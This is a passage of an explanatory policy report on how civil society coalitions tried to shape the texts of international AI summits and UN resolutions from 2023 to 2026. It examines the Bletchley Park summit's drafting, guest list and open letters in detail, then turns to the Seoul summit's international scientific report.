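# How civil society coalitions have shaped international AI safety summits and declarations

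## Who takes part, how the texts are written, and how influence can be judged

At the international AI summits, governments discuss how to govern artificial intelligence, with companies, researchers and campaigners attending. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have since hosted one each. Over the same years, the United Nations has run its own AI negotiations. All of these have produced written texts. Civil society, meaning organised groups that are neither government nor business, has tried to shape those texts, usually through coalitions, in which several groups act together under a joint letter, name or programme. None of the groups has a vote on the wording, so any influence they have comes through those who do.

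### The meetings

| Date | Meeting | Main texts | Who stands behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly | Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, a US proposal | All members, without a vote |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders' declaration; ministers' statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU; AI companies |
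| 22 September 2024 | UN Summit of the Future | Global Digital Compact | All members, without a vote |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | More than 60 countries, but not the US or UK |
| 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | All members, without a vote |
| 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | New Delhi Declaration | About 90 countries and organisations |

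The summits' guest list grew and their theme changed. Britain invited 28 governments (counting the EU as one), and the same group met again for the Seoul summit. Paris had participants from over 100 countries, according to its final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, published by Brookings, traces the shift from "safety" at the first two summits to "action" in Paris and then to the spread and use of AI in New Delhi. For campaigners, this meant starting over with each host, because a group that knew the right officials in London in 2023 had no particular standing in Paris or Delhi.

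### How a summit text is made

No treaty or charter governs the summits, so the host decides most things. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier meetings, describes a system in which the host picks the guests and sets the agenda, largely to suit its own national priorities. The UK government, for example, announced the scope and objectives of its summit in September 2023 and added the list of confirmed attendees on 31 October, the day before the summit opened (*AI Safety Summit introduction*, 2023).

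The host's officials then circulate a draft among the invited governments and negotiate the wording with them. At the top level, the negotiators are "sherpas", the personal representatives who prepare a summit for a head of government. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that Britain had sent attendees a draft dated 16 October and hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before anyone arrived at Bletchley. The October draft's statement that AI "must be" designed and used in a human-centric, safe and responsible way became "should be" in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Presumably somebody asked for the softer verb, but we can't tell who from comparing the two versions.

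The drafting of the Paris statement is better documented, because the European Commission needed its member states' approval before it could endorse anything. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025), the Commission showed drafts to national delegates on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, took their written comments, and delivered the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit. Outsiders depended on leaks. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, printed a draft dated 30 January. On 4 February, Hersey's *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (2025) reported that the drafts were growing less ambitious on human rights and job protections, among other things. A group that learned of this from the press had less than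 a week to act on it, and the text was by then effectively final.

The New Delhi declaration shows that a text can be settled before a summit begins. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft of 10 February. Three days later, in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), officials passed on the same wording for endorsement. The final version, published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), differs only in small corrections to the English. India delayed the declaration at the end of the summit to gain more signatories, not to rewrite it. Arab News, in *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*, quoted the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying, "We are just trying to maximize the number". What people said in Delhi's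 conference halls and streets that week did not change the substance of the text, though it may influence the next declaration.

### How the United Nations drafts

A UN negotiation is slower and much more open. Every member state may take part, and the President of the General Assembly usually asks two ambassadors, the co-facilitators, to draft the text. The ambassadors of Zambia and Sweden did this for the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that includes a chapter on AI. They sent all members a first or "zero" draft on 1 April 2024 (Milambo and Eneström, 2024). In their letter, they gave the dates of a webcast presentation and of the first reading, in which states go through a text together, and offered "interested stakeholders" a 90-minute online briefing. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page carries the zero draft and three later revisions,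 so anyone can see when a sentence was added or removed. CADE, in *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, records that the April draft already included a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance, so a group that first asked for such a panel in May cannot have put it there.

Civil society groups could read drafts of the Compact but did not negotiate them. The DNS Research Federation, which follows internet policy, described one consultation, on 22 August, as a string of two-minute statements with no real debate. By then the facilitators had put their third revision through a "silence procedure", under which only states can object and a text counts as agreed if none does so before a deadline. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the Compact's organisers kept the talks among states separate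 from the consultations with everyone else, which amounted to updates and exchanges of views. The G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, had insisted on a state-led process.

According to Natorski, in almost all AI diplomacy governments mostly consult companies, civil society and academics early on and then decide among themselves. They still like to call the process "multistakeholder", which means that these groups take part alongside states. His starkest example is the Council of Europe's AI treaty, where, at the United States' request, governments excluded observers from the most sensitive stage of the talks.

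### Kinds of text, and whom they bind

A *declaration* (called a "statement" at the Paris summit) is a political promise by the governments that endorse it. It has no legal force, and EU officials classified the Paris text as a "non-binding instrument". A government that dislikes the text can decline to sign it, even after attending the summit.

*Company pledges* commit only the firms that sign them. In Seoul, AI companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No authority can penalise a firm for breaking such a pledge unless a legislature turns it into law.

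A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to member states. But the Assembly has power over the UN itself, and it can use a resolution to set up a body, give it a task and set a date for its first report. The Global Digital Compact is an annex to a resolution, and governments left themselves room to apply it in light of "different national realities".

A *chair's summary* binds nobody. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of notes on the first day's roundtables at Bletchley, states that Britain was publishing it as chair and not as government policy. Other participants did not have to agree to it. A campaigner whose point appears in a chair's summary has been heard, which has some value, but no government has accepted the point.

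### The groups, their aims and their money

The lobbying reflects two sets of concerns. The *safety agenda* is to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. Its advocates argue that some of these harms could be worldwide and irreversible, so governments must act before the evidence is complete. The *equity agenda* is about who is harmed, who benefits and who decides. It covers human rights, labour, discrimination, concentrated power and the gap between rich and poor countries. Its advocates respond that AI already harms identifiable people, and that a few rich states and companies will lock in their advantage if they write the rules.

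The two can coexist. When the Paris draft leaked, Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, told Transformer that he wanted stronger action against both "systemic risks and group-based harms". Still, space in a two- or three-page declaration is limited, as is ministers' time.

*AI safety organisations* include the Future of Life Institute in the United States, ControlAI in Britain and the French Center for AI Safety. They want governments to test frontier models, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and, in some cases, halt certain kinds of development. Much of their money comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025); Jaan Tallinn of Skype; and Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave the Future of Life Institute a very large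 sum in 2021. Critics think relying on so few donors narrows what the field worries about.

*Digital rights groups*, such as Access Now and Article 19, want governments to tie AI to existing human rights law, restrict surveillance and give affected people a say. In a joint statement on the first General Assembly resolution, quoted by Natorski, Access Now and other groups complained that the model in the resolution was not truly multistakeholder. Digital rights groups are funded mostly by grants from private foundations and European governments' aid budgets, and a few also accept money from technology companies.

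*Trade unions* want protection against being dismissed or monitored by algorithms, and the right to bargain over how employers bring AI into the workplace. Members' dues fund them, so they depend less on donors than any other group discussed here. They are also used to having a formal seat at the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, where workers' delegates vote alongside those of governments and employers.

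*Academic networks* ask for shared scientific assessments, access to models for independent researchers, and institutions that can keep up with the technology. Universities, public research funds and philanthropists finance them, and sometimes the same philanthropists also back the safety organisations. Academic networks are also hard to separate from safety organisations because their members work together. The memo on the summit series, for example, has thirty authors, who come from Oxford, Tsinghua and Montréal as well as the Future of Life Institute, the French Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind.

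*Global South alliances* bring together groups from Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia and Oceania. Many prefer the term "Global Majority", which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines by economic marginalisation and by the treatment of these populations as racial minorities. It also describes an "AI divide" in which only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, while almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. The alliances want computing power, data and training, and they want their governments and citizens to be present when others write the rules. Their position is awkward because much of their funding comes from Northern foundations and agencies such as Canada's International Development Research Centre.

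Groups of every type use insider strategies (invitations, consultations and drafting advice) or outsider strategies (public letters, protest and rival events), and many use both.

### Two ideas from political science

Scholars studied this sort of pressure long before it was applied to AI. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described *transnational advocacy networks*, in which activists from several countries, linked by shared values, constantly exchange information and press governments on issues such as human rights or violence against women. In their best-known idea, the "boomerang", a group that cannot move its own government turns to allies abroad, who persuade another state or an international body to press that government. Keck and Sikkink also described "accountability politics", in which activists hold a government to what it has already said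 in public. Summit declarations contain many statements that activists can use this way, even when the original promise was vague.

Peter Haas's 1992 article in the journal *International Organization* gave the standard account of *epistemic communities*. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who agree on how a problem works, what counts as good evidence, and the broad aim of policy. Officials turn to these networks when they face a new, technical issue and are unsure where their own interests lie. Haas had in mind cases like pollution of the Mediterranean, where marine scientists shaped governments' understanding of what they were negotiating.

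Experts who advise a host have their influence early, in the choice of theme and the first draft, and often leave no public record of their requests. Advocacy networks make public demands, which are easier to trace but also easier to ignore. AI fits Haas's model only in part, because researchers disagree about how likely the gravest dangers are, and a host can choose which of them to take advice from.

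### A test of influence

Each case puts the same four questions to the evidence.

1. Did the group make its demand before the text closed?
2. Does the final wording match what it asked for?
3. Could the host, another state or a company equally well have been the source?
4. How far did the text go?

Most claims of success pass the first two tests but not the third. In an invented example, forty organisations publish a letter on 3 March asking a summit to support "independent testing of AI in hospitals". On 20 March governments adopt a declaration in which they "recognise the value of independent testing of AI in health care", and the coalition announces a victory. But if the host's health ministry had proposed the line in January, a company that sells such tests had also lobbied for it, and the phrase came from a two-year-old World Health Organization paper, the letter probably changed nothing,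 even though the wording matches just as closely. If the host had closed the text on 1 March, the letter could not have changed it, because it was published two days later.

Better evidence would be a line that was missing from a draft before the letter and present in one after it, unusual wording that only the coalition had used, or a negotiator's account of where the sentence came from. Such evidence is scarce for the summits but less so for the UN. Its absence does not show that a group failed, because campaigners sometimes spend all their effort stopping a government from deleting a sentence, and the text stays the same when they succeed.

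The fourth question has three possible answers. A *mention* means that governments name a concern, as when the Delhi signatories "underscore the importance" of energy-efficient AI. A *commitment* means that they promise to do something about it, as they did in Seoul when they undertook to identify thresholds of severe risk. A *mechanism* is a body, a process or a deadline, such as the UN's scientific panel. The Delhi signatories also "take note of" several voluntary charters and platforms. In UN documents, that phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval, under a 2001 General Assembly decision.

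## Bletchley Park, 2023: extreme risks on the agenda, unions and rights groups outside

Britain devoted the first summit to frontier AI and the worst harm it might do. Safety organisations had spent the spring of 2023 getting that subject into the news, with help from some frontier AI companies. Trade unions and many human rights groups wanted ministers to discuss the harm AI was already doing, but most of them had to make that case from outside the summit.

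### How extreme risk became the theme

The first of two open letters that spring was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. No leading lab paused. The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It warned first of propaganda and lost jobs, then of "loss of control of our civilization". More than 31,000 people have signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins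 hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded.

On 24 May 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* noted that Sunak had never publicly acknowledged such a threat before.

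Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit separate from its French namesake, released a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Because it proposed no policy, the heads of companies could sign it without promising to change anything. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the three who had met Sunak, all signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and AI professors from Chinese universities among the signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign.

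Sunak announced the summit in June. Policymakers were then "in a state of panic" about the extinction statement, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). The statement probably made it easier to win support for a summit on extreme risk. Sunak had already discussed the possibility that AI is an existential threat with three of the signatories, so the statement cannot have given him the idea.

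At the May meeting, the companies also promised to work with a new government team, which had £100 million in initial funding and later became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that the taskforce's chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The taskforce recruited researchers from the small AI safety field, which soon caused trouble.

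### Effective altruists, companies and a prime minister's ambitions

Before the summit, the British campaign group The Citizens published an investigation that blamed the summit's theme on both big technology companies and the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Some conclude that preventing human extinction matters more than almost anything else, and they have funded much of the research on AI risk.

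The investigation detailed individual people's ties to AI companies and funders. Paul Christiano, a taskforce adviser, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He had also advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, while sharing a home with the grant-maker's executive director. The government then took on Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, as a partner. David Krueger, another researcher on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had co-founded an investment firm whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. Bengio's institute had taken $10 million from Google since 2016. That autumn, reporters described a similar network in Washington, where Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal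 agencies and think tanks.

Such ties deserved more disclosure than they got. But The Citizens ended each profile with a question and had no document or witness showing that a funder or company had asked for the summit's theme. "Big Tech" was also less united than the charge implies, and a summit on frontier risk was not good news for every large company. Meta gives its models away, and *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, observed that the delegates' doubts about freely available models seemed aimed almost entirely at Meta's Llama 2.

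The Citizens thought the movement was protecting the technology industry, but a more recent critic, David Sacks, thinks it is holding the industry back. Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser and an opponent of regulation, argued in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI (Fortune, 2025). AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a more careful complaint, which is easier to defend than a claim that anyone captured the summit. The group takes long-term risks seriously but objects that effective altruism and longtermism, a related school of thought, "receive outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley.

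Defenders of the theme reply that many scientists came to the same worry on their own. Hinton had left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. The writers of the standard textbook on AI also signed the extinction statement. The Citizens itself called Bengio's credentials "unparalleled".

Sunak also had reasons of his own. He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). A week after the summit, ministers declared in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that it had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". British officials also pointed out, as CSIS recounts, that the existing international forums mostly dealt with other aspects of AI or left out poorer countries. After leaving office, Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic. In the UK government's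 *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs called him "the driving force" behind the summit. His later job doesn't show why he chose the subject in 2023, but the committee's description suggests that he needed little persuading.

### The guest list

Clifford announced in early October that only about 100 people could attend, citing the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, 2023). By 23 October the government had not named the invitees, and Byline Times (2023) complained that there was "seemingly no way to find out". About 150 people eventually came.

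The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 entries under "Academia and civil society" and 40 under industry. Eighteen of the 46 are universities or institutes attached to them. Officials also used the heading loosely, placing under it the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder; the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body; and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that was also on the industry list.

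The remaining nonprofits were split fairly evenly between the two agendas. The safety groups were the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI of Beijing and Open Philanthropy. The equity groups were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Mozilla Foundation. Nearly all are research or policy organisations with specialist staff. The list contains no trade unions and none of the big membership or human rights organisations, such as Amnesty International.

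It also included almost nobody from the Global South. The only African entry was the African Commission, and the only Latin American one was the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. The Asian entries were two Chinese organisations, a university in Singapore and a research institute in Abu Dhabi. None of these was an independent campaign group. Britain invited a much broader range of Southern governments, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, but not the people who lobby them.

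For everyone else, the government held consultations. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a second document with the same main title, summarises 24 pre-summit events. A minister attended most of them, and several were run with bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also held a roundtable with civil society groups, according to the UK government. Participants raised bias, jobs, disinformation and monopoly. Officials warned that their summary was neither government policy nor a consensus, and the events were largely for British participants.

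### The open letter of 30 October

Two days before the summit, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 48 British unions with 5.5 million members, published a letter to Sunak. The TUC had coordinated it with Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online. The letter calls the summit "a closed door event" preoccupied with the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

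The signatories contrasted those remote risks with ones that people already faced, such as "being fired from your job by algorithm", unfair profiling for a loan, biometric surveillance and discredited forms of predictive policing. They added that a few big companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists. They argued that dealing with these problems would also lay the foundations for managing future risks.

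The signatories asked only that a wide range of experts, and the communities most exposed to harm, have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work after it. They did not propose a law, a new institution or wording for the Declaration. The lack of specifics let a very broad coalition agree on the letter, but it also left sympathetic officials with no text to add to a draft.

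A wide range of groups signed, including the main American, European and international trade union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Access Now and Article 19. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which were both invited to Bletchley, also signed.

The number of organisations that signed the letter is less certain than most of the coverage suggests. Cantwell-Corn announced it for Connected by Data in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, first counting more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners" and, a few lines later, more than 100 "civil society organisations". The TUC's release has the same discrepancy, and Computer Weekly used the second version. The British Safety Council listed the Alan Turing Institute as a signatory, although the organisers had claimed only individuals associated with it. The total also grew after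 the letter was published, because the psychologist Gary Marcus, as he explained on his blog, signed after the Declaration came out. The safest description is "more than 100 signatories, including individuals".

The letter was widely covered in the press. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), compiled by the organisers, lists 49 items, including an exclusive in the Financial Times, both main BBC evening news programmes and the AFP and AP news agencies. The total slightly overstates the coverage, because ABC News, the Houston Chronicle and an engineering trade site all ran a story under the same headline, and one Guardian article dates from two weeks after the summit. The letter's website had about 4,600 visitors. Most people who heard of the letter did so through a journalist's summary, usually as the "other side" of a story about Sunak and Elon Musk.

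### Dissent inside the summit and events outside it

On 1 November, the first day at Bletchley, twelve attendees published their own statement, the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2023), which was far more specific than the open letter. The signatories called on governments to enforce existing law first and then fill the gaps with compulsory independent testing, means of redress, legal liability and regulators with the power to punish. They rejected voluntary measures and answered the usual objection about innovation by arguing that regulation had made cars, aircraft and medicines safe without stopping progress.

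They also said that the staff of any safety institute that might come out of the summit should study AI where people use it, not only in the laboratory, and be clearly independent of industry. The staff should get access to data on terms set by regulators and researchers. They added that governments should not use the need for more research as a reason to delay rules that already had enough evidence behind them.

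The signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, so the statement did not come from one camp alone. Chinasa Okolo, who later co-wrote *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, also signed. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) noted that the signatories were all based in Britain and the United States. They admitted there that they were "a limited few" and could not represent the communities AI affects, particularly those outside the Global North.

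On the second day, Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, raised some of these concerns directly with government leaders and company executives. In her speech, published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she argued that a handful of companies were tightening their hold on the economy because they controlled the data, computing power, talent and money. If everyone at the summit assumed that bigger models were better, she said, they were helping those companies, since so few others could afford the chips and cloud services. She called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room" and hoped the room would be very different at the summits in Korea and France.

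After companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, Kak welcomed independent testing but called the agreement "fragile" until legislators made it binding. She also asked what would happen to AI products already on sale.

The AI Fringe ran in London from 30 October to 3 November. Its organisers opened it to the public and wanted to widen the discussion beyond frontier safety. According to CSIS, most of the civil society organisations in London for the summit gathered at the British Library because they were not invited to it. The Fringe was hardly a counter-summit, since its report calls it a "complement" to the official event and the report's editorial team included Faculty, an AI company with a place at Bletchley, alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute and Connected by Data.

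The most unusual part was the People's Panel on AI, a citizens' jury that followed the Fringe and considered the results of the summit. Its members recommended a system of AI governance "that places citizens at the heart of decision making". The recommendation came too late for the Declaration, but unlike the open letter and the communique, it gave the organisers evidence of what members of the public wanted after hearing the arguments.

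The critics' most prominent ally that week was the US government. In a speech at the US embassy on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. CSIS read this as a diplomatic version of the sceptics' argument, and Kak quoted Harris the next day.

### What 28 governments signed

The Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published on 1 November, states the safety agenda's central concern that AI models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intends it. It does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "pause".

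Negotiators softened some of the language in the final two weeks. Britain circulated a draft on 16 October, and the parts that Milligan and Deutsch quoted were stronger in places.

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
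| "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities" | AI systems that are "potentially harmful" |

The change in the third row matters most. The draft said AI systems might pursue power for themselves, the scenario that most worries many safety researchers. The final text says they might fail to do what people intend, which could describe almost any software, and it drops the word "dangerous". Nobody has said publicly who asked for these changes, but they don't fit the idea that safety groups or their funders dictated the text.

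The Bletchley Declaration addresses the equity agenda in a paragraph near the beginning. It lists "the protection of human rights", fairness, accountability, "bias mitigation", privacy and other issues, and calls them all "critically important". It names employment, housing and justice as areas where AI is already in use and carries "significant risks". It does not mention trade unions, nor does it mention workers, surveillance, predictive policing or the market power of large companies, which were all prominent among the critics' complaints.

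The Declaration repeatedly uses the word "inclusive", but mostly about countries. Governments promise to cooperate "in an inclusive manner", to help bridge the digital divide and to support an "internationally inclusive" network of scientists. They also write that nations, companies, "civil society and academia will need to work together", a sentence that gives civil society a share of the work but not of the decisions. Fortune (2023) noted that this call to work together was awkward, given the complaints from groups that had been unable to get in.

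The declaration's wording gives more weight to frontier risks than to rights and bias. On rights and bias, governments "welcome" the efforts of others and "affirm" that the issues are urgent, but make no commitment to act. On frontier risks, they "resolve" to intensify their cooperation, set out an agenda of shared research and national safety policies, and agree to meet again in 2024, a modest mechanism for follow-up.

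### What the chair could add

Documents that did not require signatures went further than the Declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, published on 2 November, reports that participants wanted current harms tackled with "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks. It mentions discriminatory training data, the obstacles facing women and minorities, and poorer countries' limited access to AI. It also records that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, a disagreement that does not appear in the Declaration.

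Safety proposals also went further there. Some participants had suggested putting voluntary commitments into law, or presuming models to be dangerous until their makers proved otherwise. In its notes on the first day's roundtables, the UK government raised the possibility of "a pause in, some aspects of frontier AI development". The pause letter's main demand had appeared in an official document within seven months, though in a qualified form that committed no one.

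Academics and nonprofit leaders chaired four of the eight roundtables, and officials discussed the notes with the chairs before publishing them, which gave civil society insiders a real chance to influence the official record. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the session on risks to society. The notes from that session call AI an "existential threat" to democracy and human rights, and urge governments to make better use of the tools they already have. The same day, Schaake signed the communique, which called for enforcing existing laws. The similarity suggests that a chair could get a coalition's demand into the notes. Getting it into the Declaration would have required the agreement of 28 governments.

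### What the critics could still have changed

Officials had hoped to settle the Declaration by 25 October. Computer Weekly reported that, on the same day, experts at a pre-summit event at the Royal Society argued that talk of existential risk distracted from harms that were already happening. The open letter appeared five days later. Even if the negotiations overran, 28 governments were not going to reopen the text in the last 48 hours because of a letter that proposed no wording. The letter therefore fails the first question in the test of influence, at least for the Declaration. The communique and Kak's speech came even later.

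The earlier consultations had better timing. The British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* describes a private roundtable on 12 October as one of four official events meant to feed into the planning, and the leaked draft is dated four days later. Ministers afterwards told Parliament that such events had let "a range of voices" shape key decisions, but gave no example of a decision that changed. The Declaration's list of principles, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, also closely resembles one that many of the same governments had already accepted at the OECD in 2019, so they could have written it without consulting anyone.

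The chair's summary stresses current harms and cites Sunak, who had made the same point in a speech on 26 October. He may have been answering critics who had been complaining for weeks, but he could not have been answering the letter, which came out four days after the speech. The letter could in theory have influenced the summary, which was not yet final at that point.

Kak may have helped keep concentrated power in the chair's summary, but officials could have taken the point from several other sources. She spoke about it on 2 November, and the chair's summary of that date mentions "the risks of market concentration" in half a sentence near the end of a passage about skills and infrastructure. Monopoly had already come up at the roundtable on 12 October, according to the British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), and again in the government's account of its consultations.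 The roundtable on science, which a government adviser chaired, had also warned of concentrated power the day before Kak spoke.

Ciaran Martin of Oxford conceded in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit's agreements were "relatively thin on detail", but argued that it had still moved the world forward on AI safety. The summit's most tangible results were a scientific report led by Bengio and Britain's new AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models. The strongest evidence that consultation mattered concerns the institute's remit. On the eve of the summit, the government wrote that the institute would examine "social harms like bias and disinformation" as well as cyber and biological threats, and described these as risks that people had raised at the pre-summit events. Officials had an interest in making their consultation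 look useful, but they did commit the institute to examining these risks.

The communique's signatories had wanted such a body to be independent of industry and to have a right of access that did not depend on the companies' goodwill. The institute began instead with promises from the companies to let it test their models, the kind of arrangement Kak had called fragile.

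## Seoul, 2024: researchers' proposals become a scientific report and company pledges

Researchers had a more direct way into official documents at the second summit than anyone outside government had at Bletchley. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the summit, partly by video, on 21 and 22 May 2024, and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* called it a "mini summit". Shortly before it opened, Bengio and a team of researchers published the first version of a scientific report that governments had agreed to at Bletchley. At the summit, 16 companies signed pledges based on an idea that a small American nonprofit had proposed the previous September.

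### A report that governments requested but do not control

On 2 November 2023 Britain announced that the countries at Bletchley would support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) specified that the report would summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations and be published before the next summit. Britain chose Bengio as chair. He had signed both of that spring's open letters, so he was not a neutral figure in the argument about extreme risk.

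Bengio acknowledged in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the model for the report was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, but they only advise on the AI report. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair the final decision on the scope, the writers and the wording. Each participating government nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides, and any member who still objects can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording the objection. In February 2024 the UK government announced a panel of 32, including nominees from the EU and the UN.

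Under these rules, a group that wants to change the report has to convince Bengio or the writers he has picked, whereas changing the Bletchley Declaration meant winning over governments. This favours people who can argue from published research over unions whose evidence is what their members say about their jobs.

The report's interim edition came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report, the team also published two shorter updates between the full editions. The later update was Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*. Britain's AI Safety Institute has provided the secretariat from the start. In 2025 the UK government said this arrangement would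 last until the countries agree on "a suitable long-term international home".

### Civil society among the writers

The clearest record of who contributes to the report is the list in the 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which names 33 writers besides the chair. About a third worked at think tanks or specialist research groups, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Concordia AI, which had all attended the Bletchley summit. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses how companies manage AI risk, was one of three chapter leads. This puts safety organisations in a much stronger position than lobbying would, because their staff write the first draft.

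Specialists in each subject comment on the drafts first. The team then sends a combined draft to the government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. In 2026, 30 reviewing organisations were listed under "civil society" and 18 under "industry". The civil society list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation, the African Centre for Technology Studies and Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group. It also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software companies. It does not include any trade unions, or Amnesty International, Access Now and Article 19, all three of which had signed the open letter before Bletchley. The writers decide which comments to accept, so the list shows which groups had access to the draft but not whether they changed it.

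### What the report covers, and what it dropped

The first full edition covered both of the agendas that had competed at Bletchley, so rights groups could cite it as easily as safety groups could. It discussed biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, as well as bias, privacy, copyright, jobs, environmental damage and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries.

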